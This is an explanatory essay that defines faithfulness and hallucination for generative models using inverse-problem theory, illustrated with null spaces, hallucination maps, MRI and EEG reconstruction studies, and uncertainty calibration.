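# Defining faithfulness for generative models as consistency with what the evidence determines

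## What does it mean for evidence to leave an answer open?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples what images, sounds or texts are usually like, and then produces new ones. People often give it partial evidence and ask for a complete result, such as a sharp picture from a blurred photograph, a full medical scan from a short one, or a summary from an article. Researchers call the result faithful when it agrees with the evidence. But the evidence seldom determines everything the result has to show. The model supplies the rest, so a definition of faithfulness has to cover that part too.

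A photograph of a handwritten digit can be so blurred that it could show a 3 or an 8. The two digits differ only in the strokes on the left that close the loops of the 8, and the blur has smeared that region into grey. A model that draws either digit sharply adds something the photograph does not contain, because neither the strokes of an 8 nor the clean gap of a 3 is visible there.

### Inverse problems and feasible sets

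The mathematics of such cases is the theory of inverse problems. It starts from a forward model, the rule by which an unknown truth gives rise to the evidence. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write it as

y = F(x, e),

where x is the truth (the digit on the paper), e is the noise and y is the evidence. For a camera, F blurs the digit and adds the grain of the sensor. Going from x to y is easy. The inverse problem runs the other way: given y, find x.

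The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave the standard test for such problems early in the twentieth century. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is ill-posed.

The blurred digit can fail all three. Existence fails if the grain makes the photograph differ from every exactly blurred digit, though allowing for noise usually repairs that. Uniqueness fails because a 3 and an 8 both fit. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, points out that a bigger or deeper neural network cannot restore it: if two truths produce the same observation, whatever picks between them must come from somewhere other than the observation. Stability fails if two photographs that differ only in their grain come back as a 3 and an 8. Bhadra, Kelkar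 and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, express stability as an inequality,

‖x̂₁ − x̂₂‖ ≤ α ‖y₁ − y₂‖,

so that the distance between two reconstructions is at most α times the distance between the two measurements, with α below a chosen limit.

An experiment by Iagaru and colleagues helps separate the trouble caused by blur from the trouble caused by noise. They took MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, blurred and shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, and trained neural networks to restore the originals. No two digits in the collection have exactly the same shrunken version, so if there is no noise and the answer must come from the collection, every shrunken image has a single answer. The researchers saw no hallucinations in the first 100 test images restored by the network trained without noise.

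But the closest shrunken images lie only 0.2 to 0.4 apart in the experiment's measure of distance, and noise of size 0.3 or 0.6 can cover that distance. Networks trained with that much noise hallucinated, and the one trained at 0.6 did so more often and more severely. It turned one 4 into a 9 that, when blurred and shrunk again, matched the input to within the noise. The absence of 1s, 3s and 4s from the training images cannot fully explain this mistake, because the noise-free network was also trained without those digits and restored them accurately.

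So whether an answer is open depends on more than the photograph. It depends on the forward model, on the noise, and on which answers one is prepared to consider. The feasible set brings these together. Iagaru and colleagues define it as

F_y = { x ∈ M₁ : F(x, e) = y for some e ∈ E },

where M₁ is the class of possible truths and E the class of possible noise. In words, it contains every allowed answer that could have produced this evidence. Let M₁ be all grids of grey pixels, and the feasible set of the blurred digit will hold countless smudges that resemble no digit at all. Let M₁ be handwritten digits, and it holds some 3s and some 8s. If the photograph comes from a form that admits only even numbers, the 3s drop out, and the very same photograph settles the matter.

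A feature of the answer is determined if it is the same, within a stated tolerance, in every member of the feasible set, and undetermined otherwise. When all handwritten digits are allowed, the evidence determines the curves on the right and rules out a 1, but it doesn't determine the strokes on the left or whether the digit is odd or even.

An output has measurement consistency if putting it through the forward model gives back the evidence, up to noise. This can be checked without knowing the truth. Blurring either the sharp 8 or the sharp 3 reproduces the photograph, so both pass, while a 1 would fail. The check cannot distinguish the 3 from the 8 because the camera records little or nothing of the difference between them. For a linear forward model, the changes that leave the noise-free measurement exactly the same make up the null space.

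### What a learned prior adds

Membership of the feasible set is a matter of yes or no. Probabilities allow something finer. The prior, p(x), is the probability of each possible answer before anyone sees the evidence. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of this evidence if x is the truth. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of each answer once the evidence is in:

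p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a 3 and an 8 would be equally likely to produce the blurred photograph, and no other digit could. If 3s and 8s are equally common, each has a posterior probability of one half. If 8s are three times as common as 3s where the photograph was taken, the posterior probability of an 8 is three quarters. The extra confidence comes entirely from the prior, since the photograph is the same in both cases.

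A generative model contributes a prior of this kind. In older reconstruction methods, engineers wrote the prior by hand, such as a preference for smooth images. Neural networks learn it from training images, and Bhadra and colleagues observe that it is often only implicit in the training data and the design of the network. The output looks convincing because a prior learned from real digits gives almost no weight to half-closed loops or grey smears, so the model draws a crisp digit whether or not the photograph supports one. Bhadra and colleagues worry about medicine in particular, where a patient may have an abnormality that even a large training set lacks. A prior learned mostly from healthy brains will tend to fill a gap with healthy tissue.

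A model needs a prior to produce a sharp digit at all, and with a good prior it will often guess correctly, so priors are not the problem. The definition of faithfulness answers a separate question, which is what a user is entitled to expect from the output.

### The definition

An output is faithful to its evidence if it meets three requirements.

1. Agreement: wherever the evidence determines the answer, the output agrees with it.
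2. Permission: the output contains invention, meaning content that the evidence leaves undetermined, only where the task allows the model to fill things in.
3. Disclosure: whoever or whatever presents the output presents the invention as invention.

A model that turns the blurred digit into a 1 breaks agreement, but one that turns it into an 8 does not. Agreement may be enough for a decorative poster. On a scanned cheque, whether the 8 is acceptable also depends on what the bank has asked for. If the bank has asked only for digits that can be read, the 8 breaks permission, even if it is labelled as a guess. If the bank accepts guesses, the 8 is acceptable only if it is labelled as one.

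On this definition, a hallucination is content that either contradicts what the evidence determines or is invented but presented as determined. The labelled guess that the bank did not want is therefore unfaithful but not a hallucination. An unlabelled 8 is a hallucination even if the digit on the paper turns out to be an 8, because the model guessed and the user had no way of knowing that.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

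Most researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the word was first used in computer vision for the desirable detail that a program adds when it enlarges a small picture. Researchers working on text later used it to mean a fault.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an influential distinction between two kinds of hallucination. They had people mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London against a likely rival, Sadiq Khan. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" contained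 an intrinsic hallucination, because it rearranged pieces of the article into a claim the article did not support. A summary that dated the election to 2016 contained an extrinsic one, because the article gave no year, even though 2016 was correct.

Ji and colleagues gave the pair its now usual wording, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted from it. Under this wording, the claim about Khan moves from intrinsic to extrinsic if the article merely fails to confirm that Khan had been mayor. The newer wording fits the language of inverse problems much better, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the link almost explicit by calling extrinsic output "under-determined" by its source.

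Imaging researchers then adopted the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Bhadra and colleagues and on a test for models that describe videos. For a linear forward model A, it calls a hallucination intrinsic when A x̂ ≠ A x, meaning that the reconstruction x̂ and the true image x would give different noise-free measurements. An extrinsic hallucination is an error in the part of the image that does not affect these measurements.

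*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), from much the same group, shows how different intrinsic and extrinsic errors can be. The researchers planted false structures of both kinds in reconstructed brain scans. In the altered patches, the intrinsic fakes had a measurement error of 0.039, compared with 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions. The extrinsic fakes had a measurement error of 0.003, so they fitted the measurements better than the ordinary reconstructions did, but their error against the true image was nearly twice as large (0.041 compared with 0.022). A reconstruction can therefore pass the consistency check and still be badly wrong. The figures don't measure how often such errors arise by themselves, because the researchers built the extrinsic fakes to pass the check.

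"Extrinsic" changed meaning when the term moved from text to images. In text, extrinsic content may be true, like the year 2016. In imaging it is wrong by definition, because the test compares the output with the true image. Someone who has only the article can therefore label content in a summary extrinsic, but labeling content in a scan requires knowing what was in the patient's head. The three-part definition follows the text usage. Extrinsic content counts as invention even if it is true, and whether it is a fault depends on permission and disclosure.

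### Faithful to a source, or true of the world?

Faithfulness relates an output to its evidence, while factuality relates it to the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge may call it correct.

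An answer can be faithful to the evidence or correct about the world without being both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that is asked what the document says and answers "Paris" is correct but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. It answers "Tokyo", which is out of date but consistent with its training data.

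Faithfulness and correct evidence together guarantee truth only if the model isn't allowed to guess. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) rules out guessing by defining a language model as faithful only if its evidence entails everything it asserts, so a faithful model with correct evidence is also factual. If the task permits guesses, a model can work from an accurate photograph of a 3, draw an 8, label it as a guess, and be faithful even though the picture is wrong.

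"Faithful" also has an unrelated use, in which it describes accounts of how a model works rather than agreement with a photograph or a text. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) applies it to the steps a language model writes before its answer. In the stricter of its two tests, the experimenter alters a written step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) likewise treats an explanation as faithful if it correctly describes the model, whether or not the model is right about the world.

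### Who has stated which part

Agreement is the most precisely stated requirement. Iagaru and colleagues call a reconstruction consistent if it reproduces the measurement to within the noise, and realistic if it belongs to M₁. A reconstruction with both properties belongs to the feasible set, so it has every feature that all the members share and therefore satisfies agreement. For text, Bouyamourn demands more than agreement and counts any claim that the evidence leaves open as a violation. Liu and colleagues demand less than the full definition. They fix a reference world, such as a source document or a database, then mark each claim as true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations.

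Discussions of when a model may go beyond its evidence mostly describe practice. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries but more in open-ended conversation, where the reply should also engage the user. Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they improve it and are factual given the document and background knowledge. This rule is permissive in principle, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were erroneous, though the study used summarizers from 2020.

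Qiu is the clearest source on disclosure, sorting generated detail into three kinds and objecting to presenting detail as factual recovery when the measurement cannot identify it. The same passage also condemns content that contradicts the measurement and accepts plausible completion where it suits the task, so Qiu comes nearest to stating the whole definition. But the passage is informal and covers only images.

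Liu and colleagues discuss a model that gives the population of Freedonia, a fictional country, as two million. They mark that claim as unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination by itself, however confidently the model stated it. It would count as one if their definition included the missing disclosure requirement.

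## Which parts of an output does the evidence fix?

Checking an output for agreement requires knowing what the evidence determines. An exact test exists if the forward model is linear, meaning that every measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown values. An example with two pixels shows how the test works.

Suppose a sensor records only the average of two pixel brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, and the average is 5. The forward model is then the matrix A = (½ ½), and without noise y = Ax = 5. The outputs (5, 5) and (3, 7) both fit this evidence, but (3, 8) does not, because its average is 5.5. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the null space of A consists of all multiples of (1, −1).

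If the true pixel values are (6, 4), the output (3, 7) has the correct average, which the sensor measured, but the wrong difference between the pixels, which it did not measure. The error can't be detected from the reading, because (6, 4) and (3, 7) produce the same reading.

### Splitting a picture into measured and unmeasured parts

The pseudoinverse, written A⁺, makes this division exact. Given a noise-free measurement, it returns the smallest answer that fits, where size is the sum of the squared brightnesses. For an average of 5 it returns (5, 5), whose size is 50, rather than (3, 7), whose size is 58. Any picture x then splits into two parts:

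x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a picture as it is. The first part is what comes back if one measures x and applies the pseudoinverse to the result. The second part is the remainder. It lies in the null space, so measuring it gives zero. The pictures above split like this:

- (6, 4) = (5, 5) + (1, −1)
- (3, 7) = (5, 5) + (−2, 2)
- (3, 8) = (5.5, 5.5) + (−2.5, 2.5)

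The truth and the output (3, 7) have the same measured part and differ only in the remainder. Qiu uses the same split for super-resolution, the enlargement of small photographs, and writes the full-size picture as A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)z. The measurement constrains the first term, while z has to come from assumptions or a prior. *Double Descent*, a 2024 paper on linear statistical models, shows more generally that the distribution of the data depends only on the measured part of the unknowns, so the rest can be learned only from prior information.

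The pseudoinverse's answer of (5, 5) also relies on a guess, because setting the unmeasured part to zero amounts to assuming that the two pixels are equally bright.

### A test for single features

People usually want to know some feature of a picture, such as the brightness of one spot or the contrast between two spots. A linear feature is a weighted sum c·x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. The left pixel has weights c = (1, 0), the average has (½, ½), and the contrast x₁ − x₂ has (1, −1).

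When there is no noise and every picture is allowed, the evidence determines a linear feature if and only if its weights c are orthogonal to the null space, meaning c·h = 0 for every h in the null space.

1. Suppose c·h = 0 for every h in the null space. If x and x′ both fit the evidence, then A(x − x′) = 0, so x − x′ lies in the null space and c·x = c·x′. The feature is the same in every answer that fits.
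2. Suppose instead that some h in the null space has c·h ≠ 0. If x fits, so does x + sh for any number s, and moving from one to the other changes the feature by s(c·h). The feature can therefore take any value at all.

The average passes the test, since (½, ½)·(1, −1) = 0. The left pixel and the contrast fail, with products of 1 and 2. Without noise or constraints, the evidence either determines a linear feature completely or does not restrict its value at all.

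Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, takes this result from a 1973 statistics textbook and gives an equivalent version, in which c must be a weighted sum of the rows of A. Anyone can therefore compute a determined feature directly from the measurements, without a prior.

Behnam applies the test to AI agents that store notes, called memories, and retrieve some of them for each task. The developer wants to know how much each memory contributes to success, and the only evidence is a log of which memories the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. In the simplest model, the expected outcome is a baseline plus the sum of the retrieved memories' values.

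If an agent has four memories and retrieves each possible pair once, its log contains six outcomes for five unknowns (the four values and the baseline), yet it determines none of the values. Every task used exactly two memories, so adding 1 to every value and subtracting 2 from the baseline changes no prediction, which means this change lies in the null space. The log does determine the differences between the values. Adding one task that uses a single memory and one that uses three would determine all four values, whereas repeating the pairs a thousand times would still determine none. The number of measurements is therefore a poor guide to what they determine. In 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks, Behnam found no memory whose value the log determined.

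Ordinary software gives no warning of this. For the left pixel, the weights split as (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½). The pseudoinverse keeps the first piece and sets the second to zero, so the "5" it gives for the left pixel is actually the average of the two pixels. If the true values are (6, 4), it is off by 1. Behnam points out that neither the number nor its standard error shows whether the solver has set anything to zero. Behnam's program, LEDGER, runs the test before estimating and prints "undetermined" for every value that fails.

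### Constraints can settle more

The test assumes that every picture is allowed. If only some pictures are allowed, the evidence can determine pixels that it would otherwise leave open, just as knowing that the form admits only even numbers can settle a question the photograph leaves open.

Suppose brightness cannot be negative. If the average is 5, then x₁ + x₂ = 10 and each pixel can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, so the evidence fixes neither. If the average is 0, both pixels must be black. The left pixel still fails the orthogonality test, but the evidence now determines it. Under a constraint like this, a feature that passes the test is still determined, but one that fails may be determined too.

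A less trivial example is a scanner that records only the row and column sums of a two-by-two grid of pixels, a miniature version of tomography. The null space consists of multiples of the pattern with +1 in the top left and bottom right corners and −1 in the other two. If only the top left pixel is bright, at 7, the row sums are 7 and 0, and so are the column sums. The zeros force the other three pixels to be black, so the sums determine the whole image. If the top left and bottom right pixels are both 7 and the others are black, all four sums are 7, but a grid with 3.5 everywhere would give the same sums.

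Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, state the general rule, which they take from earlier work. Every non-negative picture with at most k bright pixels is the only non-negative picture that fits its measurements if and only if each nonzero member of the null space has at least k + 1 positive and k + 1 negative entries. Any other picture that fits would require darkening at least k + 1 pixels, but at most k are bright. In the grid, the null-space pattern has two entries of each sign, so the measurements determine any picture with one bright pixel but may not determine a picture with two. In the two-pixel example, the pattern has one entry of each sign, so the measurements determine only the all-black picture.

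A limit on the number of bright pixels, known as sparsity, can also cut the feasible set down to one answer. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) describes cases in which non-negativity alone leaves only one answer, so the limit adds nothing. Non-negativity deserves more trust than sparsity because negative brightness is physically impossible, while "this scan contains at most one bright spot" is a claim about the patient. If that claim is false, it can make a wrong answer look determined. A prior that makes some pictures likelier than others without ruling any out leaves the feasible set unchanged.

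### Noise makes weak measurements count as none

Suppose the two-pixel sensor has a second reading, equal to one hundredth of the contrast, 0.01(x₁ − x₂). The null space then contains only zero, so in theory the two readings determine both pixels.

But suppose each reading can be off by 0.05. For the truth (6, 4), the second reading should be 0.02. If noise raises it to 0.07, the inferred contrast is 7 instead of 2. With an average of 5, the inferred pixels are then (8.5, 1.5). The same noise in the first reading would shift each pixel by only 0.05.

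The singular value decomposition describes this in general. It splits the space of pictures into perpendicular directions that the instrument measures separately, each with a strength called its singular value. Here the singular value is about 0.71 for the direction (1, 1) and about 0.014 for (1, −1). Recovering the picture means dividing by these numbers, which multiplies the noise by about 1.4 in the first direction and 71 in the second.

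Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a truncated pseudoinverse, which leaves out directions that the instrument measures too weakly:

A_P⁺ = Σ (1/σₙ) uₙvₙᵀ, summed over n = 1, …, P.

The σₙ are the singular values from largest to smallest, and uₙ and vₙ are the matching directions in the picture and the measurements. The sum keeps only singular values above 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable amplification of noise. The directions it drops, together with the true null space, form the generalized null space. With ε = 10 the cutoff is 0.1, so the contrast between the two pixels again counts as unmeasured and the truncated pseudoinverse again returns (5, 5).

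The cutoff is sharp, but the underlying change is gradual, and Qiu likewise treats support from the evidence as a matter of degree. With both readings and noise of at most 0.05, the left pixel lies within about 2.6 of its estimate. That is precise enough for someone who needs to know its value to within 3 but not to within 1, so calling a value "determined" requires stating a tolerance.

### Hallucination maps

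The split into measured and unmeasured parts allowed Bhadra and colleagues to define two pictures of where a reconstruction goes wrong. In the notation used here, with x̂ for the output, they are:

- Measurement-space hallucination map: A_P⁺Ax̂ − A_P⁺y. This compares the measured part of the output with what the truncated pseudoinverse recovers from the data.
- Null-space hallucination map: x̂_null − x_null, where the subscript marks the part in the generalized null space. The map is set to zero at any pixel where x̂_null is itself zero.

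The measurement-space map requires only the output, the data and the forward model. The null-space map also requires the truth, so it is a tool for experiments in which the researchers already know the right answer. For the two-pixel sensor with its single reading, and a truth of (6, 4), the maps look like this:

| Output | Ordinary error | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|
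| (3, 7) | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| (3, 8) | (−3, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−3.5, 3.5) |
| (5, 5) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (6, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Errors in the measured part are easy to repair. Subtracting the measurement-space map from (3, 8) gives (2.5, 7.5), which has the right average. This repair does not change the unmeasured part, (−2.5, 2.5), so the null-space map matters more for methods that enforce consistency with the data.

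In the row for (5, 5), the output is wrong but its null-space map is blank, which is an odd feature of the definition. Bhadra and colleagues added the zero rule because they wanted the map to show only errors that come from priors, and the pseudoinverse uses no learned or hand-written prior. They acknowledge that its output can still contain artifacts. The three-part definition of faithfulness is stricter. It rules out presenting (5, 5) as two measured brightnesses, because that presents a guess as a measurement.

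Bhadra and colleagues simulated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to see what the maps add in practice. An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image line by line, and skipping lines makes the scan faster. The simulation kept one line in three, so the null space was everything on the skipped lines. The researchers added random noise and, in the test scans, also phase noise, which represented errors in the forward model.

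The study compared three ways of filling in what the scan data left undetermined. A U-Net, a type of neural network, learned from 2,500 images of adult brains to clean up flawed reconstructions. PLS-TV used a hand-written preference for images with few abrupt changes in brightness. The deep image prior fitted an untrained network to each scan, so its only prior assumptions came from the network's design. The tests used 69 adult images like those in the U-Net's training set and 69 images, taken on different scanners, from a study of children who had had epilepsy surgery.

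An ordinary error map shows the whole difference between output and truth, whatever caused it. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure. It stood out on the error map but was absent from the null-space map, because it came from phase noise rather than the priors. When the researchers processed both kinds of map in the same way to pick out the strongest coherent patches, the two sets of patches overlapped only partly across the test images. Patches from the null-space maps tended to recur in similar places, while those from the error maps were more scattered. Someone using only an error map to look for the effects of a prior would therefore have searched some of the wrong places.

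The maps also showed when the learned prior stopped helping. Bhadra and colleagues scored the flagged regions with SSIM, which measures similarity to the true image, with 1 a perfect match. On adult brains, the U-Net's median score was 0.84, compared with 0.71 for PLS-TV and 0.73 for the deep image prior. On children's brains, the U-Net's median fell to 0.75, compared with 0.73 for PLS-TV and 0.76 for the deep image prior. In one of the children's scans, the U-Net also drew a distinct false structure that neither of the other methods produced. The study was small and used a deliberately simplified scanner, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on hospital scanners. The pattern is still what we would expect mathematically, because on the skipped lines an output can be only as good as its prior, and the U-Net learned its prior from adult brains.

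### Planting false structures on purpose

Null-space maps require ground truth, which is seldom available for real scans. Human labels are an unreliable substitute. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' agreement score was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *HalluGen*, which they released in December 2025, avoids the problem by creating hallucinations deliberately, so that their positions are known in advance.

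It builds on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To restore a scan, an existing method called diffusion posterior sampling nudges the image at each step towards agreement with the measurement. HalluGen interferes with those nudges inside one to three small patches:

- For an intrinsic hallucination, it reverses the nudge, so the patch moves away from the measurement.
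- For an extrinsic hallucination, it keeps the nudge but also pushes the patch away from the true image, both in its pixels and in the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from it.

A final check discards any image that does not meet the definition of its type. The intrinsic fakes correspond to (3, 8) in the two-pixel picture, and the extrinsic fakes to (3, 7). The forward model is nonlinear because it changes contrast as well as shrinking and blurring the scan. It has no exact null space to compute, so HalluGen has to find the unmeasured changes by trial.

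The resulting collection holds 4,350 images, made up of 1,450 ordinary reconstructions and 1,450 of each type of fake. Two experts who tried to tell HalluGen's images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Yet the anatomy had changed a great deal. A standard measure of overlap between the tissue regions in the patches and the true ones fell from 0.86 to 0.36.

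The measurement errors given earlier show that a consistency check detects intrinsic fakes but not extrinsic ones. Qiu likewise says that consistency shows an output is compatible with the observation under an assumed forward model, but cannot show that null-space detail is true.

The words "under an assumed forward model" also matter, because a check that assumes the wrong model can reject the truth. Suppose the two-pixel sensor actually gives the left pixel twice the weight of the right one. The truth (6, 4) then produces a reading of 5.33. A check that assumes a plain average would reject the truth, whose average is 5, and accept (5.33, 5.33).

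Common measures of image quality detected hallucinations poorly, even with the true image for comparison. Kim and colleagues report the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen hallucinated image a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, scored 0.59 on intrinsic hallucinations and 0.51 on extrinsic ones. LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network, scored 0.51 and 0.50. Both average over the whole image, so a small false patch barely changes the result.

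The researchers' own measure, SHAFE, compares images patch by patch and gives the worst patches the most weight. Its versions scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on intrinsic fakes and between 0.72 and 0.75 on extrinsic ones. On 300 real restorations that people had labelled, the best version scored 0.79, but another scored only 0.58, the same as PSNR. The results depend heavily on which vision network supplies the features.

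Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that uses only the output and the measurement, which is all a hospital would have. It scored 0.91 on intrinsic fakes, 0.77 on extrinsic ones and 0.73 on real restorations. Extrinsic fakes agree with the measurement, so the detector must be relying on something it learned in training, either what brains normally look like or traces of the way HalluGen makes its fakes. That is also a prior, and like other priors it is limited by its training data. The training images all showed healthy adult brains, so the detector was never trained to distinguish an invented structure from a real tumour.

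## What if the evidence makes some answers likelier without settling the matter?

The feasible set contains only the answers that fit the evidence. But the usual model of noise is the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, under which large errors are rare but never impossible. A two-pixel sensor could then read 5 when the pixels average 50, if the noise were large enough. Every picture therefore belongs to the feasible set, and strictly speaking the evidence determines nothing.

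People who use a sensor conclude that the average is almost certainly close to 5, and the posterior gives the probability that it is. But the posterior combines evidence with the prior, so a probability of 95% may come from the measurement, the prior or both. A graded definition of faithfulness has to distinguish what the evidence contributes from what the prior contributes.

### Splitting the posterior in two

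In *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, Guo, Deng and Grover (2026) separate the two contributions exactly for linear forward models. They start from the null-space split and write a picture as a measured part α and an unmeasured part β. For the two pixels, let α be the average and β half the difference, so that x₁ = α + β and x₂ = α − β. The picture (6, 4) has α = 5 and β = 1.

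1. The sensor responds only to α. Once α is fixed, changing β does not change the probability of any reading, so p(y | α, β) = p(y | α). This assumes that the noise does not depend on the picture.
2. By the ordinary rules of probability, p(α, β | y) = p(α | y) p(β | α, y).
3. Bayes' theorem gives the last factor as p(β | α, y) = p(y | α, β) p(β | α) / p(y | α). By step 1 the two likelihoods cancel, which leaves p(β | α).

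The result is

p(x | y) = p(α | y) p(β | α).

The evidence y appears only in the first factor. The second factor is the prior distribution of the unmeasured part given the measured part. Repeating the reading many times would sharpen the first factor without changing the second. Evidence can still affect β indirectly. For example, if bright pictures usually have more contrast, a high average makes a large difference between the pixels more likely. That link comes from the prior, because the sensor never measured the difference.

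The same problem arises in economic models where several explanations fit the data equally well. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the prior for the part of the model that the data determine revisable, and the prior for the rest unrevisable. A prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate, but an unrevisable prior's does not. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a policy chosen with such a prior still depends on it even with unlimited data.

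### Intrinsic ambiguity and noise

Suppose each of the two pixels has a prior variance of 4, and the sensor measures their average exactly as 5. If ρ is the correlation between the pixels under the prior, half their difference has variance

V(β) = ¼(4 + 4 − 2 · 4ρ) = 2(1 − ρ).

Independent pixels give a variance of 2. A correlation of 0.9, which is reasonable for neighbouring pixels in a smooth image, gives 0.2. With a bell-curve prior, these are also the posterior variances, because the two pixels vary equally and so their average gives no information about their difference. If the pixels also have the same mean brightness under the prior, the left pixel lies between 2.2 and 7.8 with 95% probability in the independent case, and between 4.1 and 5.9 in the correlated case. The reading is the same in both cases, so the prior alone makes the second interval less than a third as wide as the first.

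Guo and colleagues call V(β | α) the intrinsic ambiguity, meaning the uncertainty that remains when the measured part is known perfectly. Despite its name, it depends on the prior as well as the instrument, because the prior determines how much the picture can vary in the part that the forward model leaves unmeasured. In the example, it changes tenfold with the prior.

Noise can add to the uncertainty about β. The law of total variance separates the two contributions:

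V(β | y) = E[V(β | α)] + V(E[β | α]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the values of α that remain plausible after the reading. The first term is the intrinsic ambiguity. The second is uncertainty passed on by noise, which arises when the best guess for β depends on α and α is itself uncertain. Suppose that half the difference tends to be 0.4 times the average, with a variance of 0.2 around that value, and that noise leaves the average with a variance of 1. The noise then contributes 0.4² × 1 = 0.16, and the total is 0.36. Repeating the reading can remove the 0.16. Reducing the 0.2 takes a different kind of measurement or a stronger prior.

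Guo and colleagues showed both contributions in MRI scans of knees. They kept 25% of each scan's spatial frequencies and trained a diffusion model to generate the missing frequencies from the measured ones. To map the ambiguity, they fixed the measured frequencies at their noise-free values, generated many versions of the rest, and recorded how much each pixel varied. As they added noise to 50 test images, the total uncertainty rose while the intrinsic ambiguity stayed level. The ambiguity had to stay level, because its map uses the noise-free measurements. Separating the two is still useful, because the total alone doesn't show whether a second identical scan would help.

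### Checking the stated uncertainty against known truths

An ambiguity map shows how uncertain a model is about each pixel, but the model may be more or less uncertain than it should be. Guo and colleagues check for this with simulation-based calibration, an established method.

1. Take a known picture and split it into its measured part α and its true unmeasured part β.
2. Give the model only α, and have it generate 200 versions of β.
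3. Reduce each version, and the true β, to a single number, such as the overall size ‖β‖.
4. Count how many of the 200 numbers are smaller than the true one. The count is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat this for hundreds of pictures and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the model has the right distribution, the truth is one more draw from it and is equally likely to have any rank, so the histogram is flat. The truths pile up at low ranks if the generated versions are too large, and at high ranks if they are too small. For example, if a model of the two pixels used a variance of 0.2 when the real variance was 2, it would generate differences so small that half of the true differences would be larger than about 97% of the generated ones.

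A flat histogram does not prove that a model is calibrated. The test checks only the chosen number, so a model that gets the size of β right can pass even if it gets the shape wrong. A model that ignored α and drew β from its overall distribution would also produce a flat histogram.

Guo and colleagues first ran the test on an artificial problem with 32 measured and 64 unmeasured dimensions, all normally distributed, where the right answer has an exact formula. The diffusion model's variances averaged 0.985 times the correct ones, and its histograms over 500 test cases were nearly flat.

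Results were worse on a more realistic problem, which was to work out where in the brain electrical activity came from using electroencephalography (EEG), which records that activity through sensors on the scalp. With 60 sensors and 4,699 possible locations, at least 4,639 dimensions go unmeasured. The researchers simulated activity in one to three patches and paired a single model of the measured part with two models of the unmeasured part, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (another kind of generative model).

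On 450 test cases, the reconstructions were almost equally good, with correlations to the truth of 0.698 for the diffusion model and 0.693 for the autoencoder. But in the ambiguity maps, the diffusion model was most uncertain about deep regions and the midline of the brain, where EEG is known to be weak, while the autoencoder showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Both models failed the calibration test. The diffusion model generated too much unmeasured activity, the autoencoder generated too little, and both spread the activity more thinly than the true patches.

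The correlation score did not reveal these problems because it compares the truth with the average of 200 generated versions, and averaging removes the spread needed to assess calibration. The autoencoder's problem was visible on the map, but the diffusion model looked sensible there, and its problem showed only in the histogram. A medical system built on the autoencoder would break the disclosure requirement even if it printed its uncertainty beside every location, because it would report near-certainty about activity that the sensors cannot locate.

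### What if the prior is wrong?

The test's true answers come from the same simulated source as the training data, a weakness that no choice of summary number can fix. If activity in real brains does not come in one to three neat patches, a model can pass the test and still be badly wrong about patients.

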